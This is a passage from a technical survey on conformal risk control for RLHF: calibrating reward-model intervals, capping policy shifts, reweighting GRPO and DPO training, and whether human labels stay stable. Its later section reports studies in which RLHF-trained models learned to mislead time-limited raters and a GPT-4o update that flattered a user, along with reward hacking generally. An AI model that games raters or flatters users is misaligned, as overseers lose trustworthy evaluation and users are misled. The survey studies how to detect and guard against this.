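Ordinary risk control requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, but many losses do not. Suppose a response contains two true claims with confidence scores of 0.6 and 0.7 and a false one with a score of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, one third of the retained claims are false. That fraction rises to one half at 0.65 and to one at 0.8, then falls to zero at 0.95 because no claims remain.

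*Conformal Policy Control* extends risk control to such losses with the same search from the safe end. Its method, generalized conformal risk control (gCRC), picks the least conservative threshold for which the usual estimate of the expected loss is at most α at that threshold and every safer one. The expected loss is then at most α + Kε if the data are exchangeable, the safest threshold has a loss of at most α, and changing the threshold by d changes any loss by at most K · d. Here ε is the average absolute change in the selected threshold when one example replaces another.

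The extra term is the price of dropping the one-way requirement. The guarantee claimed for the threshold rule in *SCOPE* has no such term.

The condition on K is hard to meet for the share of false claims, which jumps whenever a claim drops out. No finite K limits a jump, so the theorem strictly applies only to a smoothed version of this loss. Policy control avoids the problem because the loss of a given response stays fixed and only the policy has to change smoothly with β, which the ratio cap ensures.

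### Tests without human preferences

*Conformal Policy Control* reports four main experiments, and three of them test policy control.

| Experiment | What the method adjusts | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question answering | threshold for keeping claims | comparison with reference answers |
| Active learning | policy for selecting training data | artificial rule about the inputs |
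| Sequence design | language model that proposes sequences | synthetic test function |
| Bayesian optimization | policy for choosing the next point to try | artificial constraint |

The medical experiment tests only gCRC, since the responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo and no policy changed. Over 25 random splits, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target tested. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. One alternative replaced each response's loss with the highest loss at any stricter threshold, which makes ordinary risk control valid but very cautious.

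In the active learning experiment, a Gaussian process model was used to choose which examples to label next from data on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The policy favoured examples the model was uncertain about, and these tended to break the artificial rule. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target while the prediction error fell. The error was sometimes lower than without control, probably because fewer labels went to examples that broke the rule.

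The sequence design experiment is the closest to RLHF. A 14-million-parameter language model proposed improvements to 32-token sequences, and a formula determined whether each sequence was feasible and how good it was. The safe policy learned from improvements found by a genetic algorithm. Later policies were trained on feedback from the formula using direct preference optimization, a common method for training language models on pairs of better and worse responses.

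Without control, more than 80% of samples soon became infeasible. With control, the infeasibility rate followed the chosen tolerance and the scores still improved. At tolerances above 60%, the best sequences were slightly better than those found without control. A designer who can easily discard bad sequences might accept a tolerance that high, but a chatbot developer would not accept it for harmful responses. So the finding that safety can improve performance does not apply at the low tolerances that RLHF would need.

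None of the experiments uses human preference labels. The experiments show that the cap can control a policy's loss when a fixed rule determines that loss and the model has far fewer options than a chatbot. For a chatbot, useful optimization may require likelihood ratios so large that any cap tight enough to pass calibration would undo most of the optimization.

### Limiting the risk of each deployment

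A team that deploys one policy may care more about that policy's expected loss than about the average over calibration sets. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a stronger guarantee, that in each round of training the chosen policy's expected loss exceeds α with probability at most δ.

The method starts from a finite list of candidate policies and estimates the risk of each one from reweighted past data. It then adds a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate on the whole list with probability 1 − δ. The team may deploy any candidate whose estimate plus margin is at most α. Since the margin covers all candidates at once, the team can pick its favourite among those that pass without reintroducing the selection bias. If no candidate passes, the team deploys a known safe policy.

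The method multiplies each example's contribution to the estimation error by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, then sums the results for each candidate and records the largest sum. It repeats these steps many times and sets the margin to the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded sums.

One very uncertain candidate raises the margin for the entire list. In the exploit example with 200 ratings and δ = 10%, the margin is about 8 percentage points if the list includes the uncapped policy. With that margin added, even the safe policy's estimated miss rate of about 5% exceeds the 10% limit, so the team has to fall back on the safe policy. If the list stops at a cap of 1, the margin is less than 3 points and that cap passes.

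The guarantee is also only asymptotic, so it may not hold exactly after a given number of rounds. The proof requires a finite set of actions, and policies that stabilize over time and give every action at least some fixed minimum probability. These conditions suit a choice among six stocks much better than a language model, which gives most individual responses a probability close to zero.

Guo and colleagues ran four experiments, but only two involve a policy that learns from the data it collects. One policy diagnoses breast cancer, with a limit of 4% on missed cancers, and the other picks one of six stocks, with a limit of 10% on picking the worst. In the third experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answers multiple-choice safety questions or abstains, and at most 10% of its answers should be wrong. Its 11 versions come from an earlier training run, so the calibration labels do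 not affect training. The rule for abstaining also gives some answers a probability of exactly zero, which violates the condition on minimum probabilities.

The method had the lowest risk in all three experiments and met its target at least as often as required. The comparison with *Conformal Policy Control* is incomplete because Guo and colleagues used its search rule without the ratio cap.

The fourth experiment repeats the medical claim filtering with 1,000 random splits, again without any policy change. gCRC was less cautious but did not keep the share of false claims below the target in the required 80% of splits. The new method met that requirement and kept more true claims than an older high-probability method that tests each threshold separately.

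### Comparison with the KL penalty

RLHF's KL penalty already limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but its coefficient does not correspond to any particular risk. In the exploit example, the optimized policy has a KL divergence of 0.28 nats from the reference, and the interval misses 28% of its ratings. If the 5% of responses with the higher score were good ones that the interval covers, the KL divergence would be the same but coverage would not fall.

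The average in the KL divergence can also hide large changes in rare responses. If a dangerous response becomes a thousand times as likely, going from one in a million to one in a thousand, this adds less than 0.01 nats. A limit on the ratio rules out such a change. If no response becomes more than twice as likely, the KL divergence is at most 0.69 nats and a miss rate of 5% can at most double, whatever the new policy looks like. (After division by ψ(x), the actual ratio can be somewhat higher than β. With a cap of 1.6 in the example, exploits become exactly twice as likely.)

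Developers can tune the KL coefficient until the measured risk looks acceptable, but each setting requires new responses and labels, and picking the setting that looks best reintroduces the selection bias. Such tuning can also be an indirect way to control risk. In the Bayesian optimization experiment, a standard method exceeded the 40% limit on violations at all three sampling temperatures tested, although lower temperatures seemed to help slightly in early rounds. With the ratio cap, violations stayed well below 40% at every temperature, and the results were about as good or better.

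*Conformal Policy Control* also proves its guarantee for other control parameters, provided that the policy's log-probabilities change smoothly enough with them. The KL coefficient is a poor choice because small changes in it can change the policy too sharply. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.01, a 1% change in the coefficient can change a response's probability under the optimal policy by a factor of about 2.7, whereas a 1% change in the ratio cap changes a response's probability by at most about 1%. A team can still train with a KL penalty and apply the cap afterwards, since the method works with any optimized policy whose probabilities are available.

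## Using interval width to guide training

Reweighting, recalibration and limits on the policy are all meant to preserve a stated level of coverage or risk. A less demanding approach gives up exact coverage and uses only the relative width of the intervals. Training can give less influence to rewards whose intervals are much wider than others. This only requires the widths to separate unreliable rewards from reliable ones, which they might still do after a shift has cut coverage from 90% to 70%.

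A signal of this kind can help even without a guarantee. Yu and colleagues' penalty on atypical responses had no guarantee, but it raised accuracy under best-of-512. The signal must differ between responses, so intervals with a fixed width of ±q won't work.

### Unreliable rewards in GRPO

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* applies this idea to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them with the reward model and computes an advantage for each one:

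advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

One overrated response can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and the group has four responses. A concise, useful one scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords and bold type scores 20. The group mean is 9, so the useful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66. Training therefore makes the better response less likely.

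The paper's method, UARM, trains the reward model to output K + 1 quantiles of the human rating, at levels 0, 1/K, 2/K, ..., 1. The loss is the sum of quantile losses like the one Park and colleagues used for process rewards. UARM uses the median as the reward.

Neighbouring quantiles divide the scale into K pieces, and each piece should contain the rating with probability 1/K. The nonconformity score is the smallest number m for which the narrowest run of m adjacent pieces contains the human rating. Suppose K is 4 and the quantiles are 1.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0. The narrowest single piece runs from 3.0 to 3.2, the narrowest pair from 2.5 to 3.2, and the narrowest run of three from 2.5 to 4.0. A rating of 3.1 has a score of 1, a rating of 4.0 has a score of 3, and a rating of 2.0 has a score of 4.

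The usual conformal rule turns the calibration scores into a threshold, again counted in pieces. Every new response gets an interval with that many pieces, but the pieces are wide where the reward model is unsure. Calibration sets only this number, so the differences in width between responses come entirely from the trained quantiles, which have no distribution-free guarantee.

The paper proves marginal coverage for responses that are exchangeable with the calibration set. The proof assumes that the narrowest run of more pieces always contains the narrowest runs of fewer pieces, although the theorem does not list this as a condition. This assumption can fail when annotators are split. If half would rate a response 2 and half would rate it 4, the quantiles might be 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 3.95 and 4.05. The narrowest single piece runs from 3.95 to 4.05, but the narrowest pair runs from 1.8 to 2.2.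 A rating of 4 therefore has a score of 1, but a threshold of 2 gives the interval from 1.8 to 2.2, which excludes it.

### Reweighted advantages

UARM treats the width of each interval as a measure of noise in the reward. For 90% intervals, the formulas are

noise variance = (width / 1.645)²

signal variance = group variance − average noise variance

new advantage = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

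If the signal variance would be zero or negative, the method sets it to a tiny positive number.

Suppose the buzzword response has an interval 9.9 points wide and the other three have intervals 1.6 points wide. The noise variances are then about 36 and 1. The group variance is 44, which leaves a signal variance of about 34. The advantage of the buzzword response falls from 1.66 to 0.92, so it has much less influence.

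The advantage of the useful response barely changes, from −0.15 to −0.17. The formula keeps the ordinary group mean of 9, and no weight can change the sign of an advantage, so training still makes the worse response more likely and the better one less likely. If the mean used the same reliability weights, it would be 7.4, and the useful response would get a positive advantage.

The noise formula also seems to divide by the wrong constant. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated variance. If the average noise variance then exceeds the group variance, all the advantages in the group shrink to almost zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

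Interval width is a useful guide only if the intervals are wide for the responses the reward model overrates. A reward model that has learned to associate a confident tone with high ratings may give a narrow interval to a confident wrong answer, so that answer keeps its full advantage. A wide interval may only mean that annotators disagree. Reducing the weight of such responses makes training less sensitive to taste but does not make it safer.

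### Coverage at every input

Using width to judge single responses would be easier to justify if the intervals had conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for each response separately. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this and still give informative intervals.

A particular response several paragraphs long is so rare that the labelled data almost certainly do not contain it. If annotators would always rate it 1, conditional coverage requires its prediction set to contain 1 with probability at least 90%. If they would always rate it 5 instead, with everything else unchanged, the labelled data would look the same, so the method would return the same sets, and these must also contain 5 with probability at least 90%. The same argument applies to 2, 3 and 4, so the set must contain at least 4.5 of the five ratings on average.

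Vovk, Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues have proved versions of this result. If the scale has no limits, the interval must be infinitely long on average.

Marginal coverage still guarantees some coverage within large groups. Intervals with 99% marginal coverage cover at least 90% of the ratings in any group that makes up a tenth of the responses, because even if every miss fell in that group, its miss rate would be only 10%. This argument gives no useful guarantee for an individual response, which makes up far too small a share of the total.

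*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proves a form of conditional coverage under three extra assumptions. The calibration and test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the distribution of ratings for each response must have a single peak, and, most importantly, the learned quantiles must converge to the true ones as the data grow. Then, for all but a small share of responses, coverage is at least 90% minus a small error, and both the share and the error shrink to zero as the data grow.

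The result depends mostly on the assumption that the estimated quantiles converge to the correct ones. If the quantiles were correct, the range from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile would already contain 90% of the ratings for each response, without calibration. A reward model with correct quantiles would also not overrate exploits.

The theorem's exception also matters more after optimization. At any finite sample size, the theorem allows the quantiles to be wrong for a small share of the reference policy's responses, say 1%, and optimization may make the policy produce those responses more often.

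### Accuracy on the most confident half

The experiments test whether UARM's interval widths identify accurate predictions. Each method ranked the test examples by its own measure of uncertainty, and the evaluation used only the half with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives R² for helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, a data set of rated responses. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect.

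| Method | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.544 |
| Weighted conformal | 0.438 | 0.545 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.476 | 0.469 |
| MCNF, a method without conformal calibration | 0.527 | 0.428 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.387 |

UARM also had the highest R² on the other two data sets, with 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.770 and 0.955 for the best alternatives. The results have no error bars, so UARM's narrow lead over MCNF on HelpSteer may not be meaningful.

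UARM's larger lead over weighted and adaptive conformal prediction does not show that it would handle a policy shift better, because those two methods adjust intervals after a change in the data and the original test sets contain no such change. They are also not designed to rank examples by difficulty. When intervals are based on absolute errors and there is no shift, weighted conformal prediction gives every example an interval of nearly the same width.

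A method that selects half the data can raise its R² on that half by choosing examples whose ratings vary more, even if its errors are just as large. UARM also has a lower mean squared error, which suggests that its higher R² does not come only from selecting such examples.

These figures describe predictions on held-out data. The results do not include coverage rates for that data or for responses from an optimized policy, so they do not test the coverage theorems.

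According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO, but the experiments section includes no policy training. The limitations section lists broader evaluation of online RLHF as future work. It also lists severe distribution shift during optimization as something that may affect the method's reliability, because the calibration set comes from the training distribution. The evidence so far supports using UARM's interval widths to decide which ratings to trust for responses similar to the training data, but it doesn't show whether using the widths in training improves a policy.

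### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

UARM reduces the influence of an uncertain reward but leaves its value unchanged. A pessimistic method lowers the value, for instance by training on the lower end of each interval. This can reverse the order of two responses. If the buzzword response had an interval from 5 to 21 and the useful one an interval from 7 to 9, the useful response would rank higher, with a reward of 7 compared with 5.

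The guarantee for each interval does not extend to the response with the highest lower end. Picking that response favours intervals whose lower ends exceed the true rating, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

*LatentCP-DPO* builds pessimism into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy so that the policy itself defines the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, this is

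β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO maximizes the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed winners. For a single comparison, this probability keeps rising as the winner's lead in reward grows, so no finite lead is optimal. DPO can therefore overfit when comparisons are few or noisy.

For pairwise judgments, the pessimistic version works as follows:

1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on some of the labelled comparisons.
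2. Calibrate on the other labelled comparisons, with the negative log of the pilot's probability for the human label as the nonconformity score. For each new pair, this gives {A}, {B}, {A, B} or the empty set, with a miss rate of at most γ.
3. Convert the set of labels into a set of possible reward differences. Keep every difference for which the Bradley-Terry model gives the labels in the set a total probability of at least 1 − γ/α. If no difference qualifies, keep them all.
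4. Collect new prompts with pairs of responses but no preference labels. Train the final policy on these pairs to maximize its expected log-likelihood under the worst reward difference in each set.

With α = 30% and γ = 4%, the set {A} means that humans prefer A with probability at least 86.7%, which corresponds to a lead of at least 1.87 points. The set {A, B} places no limit on either the probability or the lead.

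If z is the reward of A minus the reward of B under the new policy, the training objective for a pair with the set {A} is

log σ(z) − (γ/α) · max(0, z)

For {A}, the objective is highest when the policy's preference for A is 1 − γ/α, or 86.7%, so training does not push it towards 100%. For {A, B}, the objective is log σ(−|z|), which is highest at z = 0, where the relative odds of the two responses are the same as under the reference policy. An uncertain pair therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference, rather than just counting for less. If γ is half of α or more, a pair with the set {A} has the same effect, and the policy learns no preferences.

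The coverage proof uses Markov's inequality. Under the true reward difference, the probability that a label falls outside the conformal set is at most γ on average. The set of reward differences excludes the true one only for pairs where this probability exceeds γ/α. By the inequality, at most a fraction α of pairs exceed that threshold.

This gives a guarantee for unobserved rewards, but only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. If its probabilities are off by Δ on average, the bound on the miss rate becomes α(1 + Δ/γ). With α = 30% and γ = 4%, an average error of four percentage points doubles the bound to 60%.

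In a simulation with known rewards for rankings of six responses, the method's sets were meant to contain the true rewards 70% of the time but contained them 97.5% of the time. Coverage stayed at about 98% when up to 10% of the rankings had two adjacent responses swapped. Because Markov's inequality is loose, the sets are larger than they need to be, and training is more pessimistic than the chosen α suggests.

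### What the pessimistic policy can lose

The paper also bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best one in the KL-penalized objective. With high probability, the shortfall is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

- the error from the limits of the policy class, which is zero if the class contains the best policy
- the conformal uncertainty, which grows with the share of pairs that have no single-label set
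- the estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of unlabelled pairs

The constant is too large for the bound to give a useful number. When rewards differ by at most one point, the constant is more than 27,000 times a coefficient for how well the comparisons cover the best policy's responses, divided by 2β. The conformal term is often large as well. Its maximum is 1, and it is about 0.8 if two thirds of pairs have the set {A, B}, α is 30%, γ is 10% and there are 500 calibration pairs.

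The coverage coefficient accounts for the change of policy. The calibration pairs and the unlabelled pairs come from the same distribution, so training does not break exchangeability between them. But the new policy produces different responses, and the coefficient measures how much small errors on the comparison data can grow on those responses. The theorem assumes that the coefficient is finite.

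More unlabelled pairs cannot remove the conformal term. The lower bound in *LatentCP-DPO* shows that in some problems, with probability at least 1/16 after an unfavourable pilot run, the shortfall is at least a constant times

d/n + (1 − 2γ/α)² · (γ + 1/n_cal)

where d measures the complexity of the policy class and n_cal is the number of calibration pairs. The second term does not depend on n. This makes sense given the objective. If humans prefer A in 75% of comparisons but the set is {A, B}, training aims for 50% however many unlabelled pairs there are.

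The lower bound describes constructed worst cases, and the remaining bias can be small. In a simulation with pairwise judgments, the shortfall fell from 0.00057 with 128 unlabelled pairs to 0.000027 with about a million, which was almost its minimum.

On human preferences from HelpSteer2, a model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted the preferred response in 59.7% of 1,200 test pairs after LatentCP-DPO and in 58.4% after ordinary DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could be noise. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on ranked responses, reached 66.6% and 66.5%, respectively.

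A test with 20% of the training labels deliberately flipped gives clearer evidence of a benefit. Ordinary DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% after four passes over the data to 54.1% after eight, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. LatentCP-DPO mainly protected against training for too long, since stopping ordinary DPO after four passes would have given almost the same accuracy.

The paper compared the responses themselves by scoring them with another reward model on 128 prompts. The pessimistic policy's responses scored only slightly higher. The paper did not train on the policy's own new responses, leaving that to future work.

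### Weighting preferences by the reliability of the answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, apply conformal prediction to the answers being compared. They argue that a preference between two unreliable answers carries little information, however sure the judge is. Their method multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight u:

−u · log σ(reward of winner − reward of loser)

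The same weight works for training a reward model and for DPO.

To get the weights, they sample several answers to each prompt. An answer has a low nonconformity score if it appears often among the samples and resembles the most common one. They build two conformal sets from these scores, with 50% and 80% coverage. If both answers in a pair belong to the same set, u is that set's quantile. If they belong to different sets, u is the average of the two quantiles.

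This definition does not specify which weight applies to an answer in both the 50% and 80% sets. Sets built from the same scores are nested, so this affects every answer in the 50% set. The definition also does not define a weight for answers outside both sets. The answers that the 80% set adds are less typical than those in the 50% set, although Chen and colleagues describe the set with higher coverage as more reliable.

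Conformal coverage does not justify the weights. If the prompts are exchangeable with the calibration data, an 80% set contains a correct answer for at least 80% of prompts. But a set of ten answers counts as a success even if only one is correct, so coverage does not imply that 80% of the answers in the set are correct. Chen and colleagues prove nothing about the trained policy, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

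The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three data sets (summaries, instructions and web-based answers), with 100 calibration examples from each data set. GPT-4o scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 100. Weighting improved the average score in all 18 combinations of model, data set and training method, by between 0.31 and 1.62 points. On summaries, GPT-4o preferred the weighted model's response to the ordinary DPO model's in 56% to 64% of comparisons.

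The improvement is consistent but small. AI systems supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the new responses. Training with the same weights shuffled among the comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from the reliability of the answers.

*LatentCP-DPO* reports an outside test of the idea, using an adapted version because the data set's responses were fixed. The adapted method predicted 66.5% of pairwise preferences correctly, the same as ordinary DPO.

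## Whether humans would still label the same response the same way

Reweighting old ratings and capping the policy both rely on people rating a given response just as they would have during calibration. A team can reuse its old ratings after every policy update as long as this holds, but if people would now rate the same response differently, even exact likelihood ratios can give the wrong threshold.

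### Why optimization might leave the labels unchanged

Raters see a text but not the policy that wrote it. If the input is the full prompt and response, and the team keeps the same pool of raters, instructions and interface, a new policy changes how often each text appears but not how raters judge it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the stricter assumption that human judgment is a fixed function of the response, so a given response is always judged correct or always judged incorrect.

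Weighted conformal prediction allows raters to disagree with each other, and even with themselves, as long as the probability of each rating for a given text stays the same. If 30% of raters would have given a response a 5 before training, 30% must still do so afterwards. Noisy labels make the intervals wider but do not invalidate them.

### How labels change when the text does not

Companies replace raters and rewrite guidelines, and new raters may understand the same instruction differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator can be consistent, but the ratings will shift if a new contractor supplies more annotators who interpret the word one way.

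Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much labels depend on which annotators are in the pool. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so the 18.6% overstates the difference between the inconsistent annotators and the rest. But they report that the inconsistency is biased in one direction, which random removal would not explain.

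Ratings also depend on what else a rater has seen. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychological research in which presentation order and irrelevant alternatives influenced people's choices. In RLHF, such effects would let the policy influence the labels directly. Raters who spend a week on the reference policy's responses might give a decent answer a 4. After optimization, most responses in their queue are more polished, and the same answer might get a 3, even with the same raters, guidelines and interface.

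A team can define the target as the rating a response would get in a queue of reference-policy responses, and collect later ratings in such a queue. This is simpler than treating the whole session as part of the input, which would make the likelihood ratio a product over all the responses in the session. If weighting for one response preserves 90% of the effective sample size, weighting for 50 independent responses preserves about 0.5%.

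Many annotators may also have weak preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose between two AI responses and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants detected only 9% of these swaps. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of them.

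A weak preference does not by itself violate stability, since a coin flip has the same distribution every time. But small changes in wording or display can shift the label more easily when the preference is weak, and Wu cites research that found such shifts. Wu's participants agreed with the data set's original labels on only 56.1% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Random noise alone could explain such low agreement, so it does not prove that the distribution of labels had changed.

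Labels can change even after the raters have finished. According to Wu, correcting a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback data set changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

A team can test whether raters still label responses the same way by putting some calibration responses back into their queue. If nothing has changed, the old intervals should still miss about 10% of the new ratings. With 200 repeated responses, the standard error of the miss rate is about two percentage points, so a large change would be visible. The test is less informative about kinds of response that were rare during calibration but that the new policy favours.

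### Stable raters and unstable summaries

If a team computes its weights from an embedding, labels have to be stable given the embedding. Stable raters cannot ensure this, because many texts share the same or nearly the same embedding:

P(rating | embedding) = Σ P(rating | text) · P(text | embedding)

The sum runs over all texts with that embedding. Raters determine the first factor, and the policy determines the second. If the embedding captures topic but not tone, as in the earlier example, a policy that produces more confident-sounding exploits makes the ratings for a given embedding worse, even though the raters have not changed.

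Embeddings taken from the reward model are especially risky, because they may omit the same flaws that its scores miss.

### When raters approve of wrong answers

Intervals can cover human ratings at the guaranteed rate even when the ratings are wrong. If people have always approved of a certain kind of fabricated quotation, a policy that learns to produce such quotations changes which texts appear but not how people rate them. The stability assumption therefore holds, and a correctly weighted interval covers the high ratings that people give to these false answers.

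Optimization could make this worse by favoring errors that raters overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two seven-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 raters had three minutes to check each answer against the story. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. Training barely improved correctness but raised approval. The last two columns show how often raters approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

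| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters put at least as much effort into checking the new answers, so carelessness does not explain the increase.

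In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. They also found that the reward model did not see the story at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they used a newer model, full stories and the general reward, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

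However, Chandna and colleagues' results do not show that the missing text caused the original effect. When they cut the stories again while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They also did not repeat the human study.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who ran the original study. They argue that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check long sources. But the raters in their study did have the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

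The programming result is more robust. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. But the result depends on ten students, whose error rate rose by a barely statistically significant amount (p = 0.049). The reward also came from two simple tests instead of a model trained on human labels, so it is uncertain how much ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to spot.

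There is less doubt that training for approval can produce flattery. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have misled people but attribute this to training on user feedback, which they distinguish from annotator feedback.

If errors do become harder to spot, known error rates stop being a reliable way to correct approval figures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues correct the verdicts of LLM judges with a classical formula:

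share correct = (share approved − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

They report that the estimate stays unbiased when the test data differ from the calibration data, as long as both error rates stay the same. Suppose a team applies the formula to human raters who approve 80% of correct programs. As in the programming study, the raters approve 29.6% of incorrect programs before the model is trained and 47.9% afterwards. If 40% of programs are correct throughout, approval rises from 50% to 61%. Using the old error rates, the formula estimates that 62% of programs are correct after training.

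In this example, raters may judge each program just as they did before. The probability of a label given a program's text can stay the same even if its probability given the program's correctness changes.

A guarantee about quality needs calibration labels that measure quality, such as verdicts from experts without a time limit. Training the ordinary raters to recognize fabricated evidence would also help, but they would then label old texts differently, which would violate the assumption that allowed the team to reuse the earlier ratings.

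### The price of a budget for label change

Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, allow the labels to change by a limited amount. Their method, weighted robust conformal prediction, reweights the calibration errors by the likelihood ratio as usual. It then guards against every change in the labels for which the KL divergence of the new label distribution from the old one is at most ρ at each input. (The method also works with other measures of divergence.)

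Let δ be the interval's miss rate if the labels had not changed, and m its miss rate after the change. The KL divergence between two distributions limits how much the probability of any single event can differ between them, and a miss is such an event. So m must satisfy

kl(m ‖ δ) = m ln(m/δ) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − δ)) ≤ ρ

To get 90% coverage in the worst case, the team solves kl(0.1 ‖ δ) = ρ for δ below 0.1 and calibrates at a miss rate of δ. A finite interval then needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration labels, and usually more if the weights are unequal.

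The table illustrates the effect for ratings that are normally distributed around the reward model's prediction with a standard deviation of one point. Moving the mean rating by d points then uses a budget of d²/2.

| Budget ρ, in nats | Change in mean rating it allows | Miss rate δ to calibrate at | Fewest labels | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% | 9 | ±1.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 points | 6.3% | 15 | ±1.86 |
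| 0.1 | 0.45 points | 1.7% | 60 | ±2.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 0.026% | about 3,800 | ±3.65 |
| 1 | 1.41 points | 0.00018% | about 570,000 | ±4.78 |

With a budget of 1 nat, the interval must miss no more than about 1.8 in a million old labels. This requires 570,000 labels, about 17 times the number of prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model.

The intervals are so wide because the method assumes no particular kind of change. If a team knew its new raters were exactly one point stricter, an interval of ±2.3 would be enough. A budget that allows for this change requires ±3.65, which covers a whole 1-to-5 scale unless the prediction is near one end.

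If new raters give a response a rating that the old raters would never have given it, the KL divergence is infinite and exceeds any finite budget. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that the label is a fixed function of the text, in which case any change in how a response is labelled makes the divergence infinite.

A budget also makes errors in the weights more harmful. Ai and Ren bound the coverage lost when a team estimates the likelihood ratio. For 90% intervals, their bound is about 2.7 times as large with a budget of 0.1 nats as with no budget, and about 5,000 times as large with a budget of 1 nat. Computing the exact ratios from the two policies avoids this loss.

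A team that weights by an embedding could use the budget to allow for what the embedding omits. If the prompts and raters are unchanged, the omitted part contributes at most the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over inputs. That divergence is 0.28 nats in the exploit example, which requires about 430 labels, and 0.64 nats for best-of-4 sampling, which requires about 15,000.

### What only new labels can show

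A team can't determine from unlabelled text how large the budget should be. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) replaces the budget with a small number of new labels and an assumption about posterior drift, which is a change in the probability of each label given the response. It assumes that these probabilities may change but that the order in which they rank responses stays the same. For example, old raters might approve response A with probability 80% and response B with probability 60%, while stricter new raters approve them with probabilities of 50% and 30%. A model trained on many old labels still ranks the two correctly, so the new labels are needed mainly to set the threshold.

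The method calibrates on old and new labels together. Its weights for each label depend on how the distribution of inputs with that label has changed. Computing these weights requires the label probabilities under both sets of raters, so knowing how the policy changed is not enough. How raters rank responses can also change, for instance if a new guideline favours short answers over thorough ones. Using the old model's ranking would then produce needlessly large prediction sets.

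A team without new labels cannot avoid assumptions of this kind. Han, Qu and colleagues prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) for class-conditional coverage, which requires the target rate separately for each true label. With a 90% target, rating intervals would have to cover 90% of the responses that people rate 1, 90% of those they rate 2, and so on. In one of the paper's image experiments, ordinary conformal sets covered 98.1% of labels overall but only 19.2% in the worst class. Rating intervals with good overall coverage could likewise miss most of the 1s.

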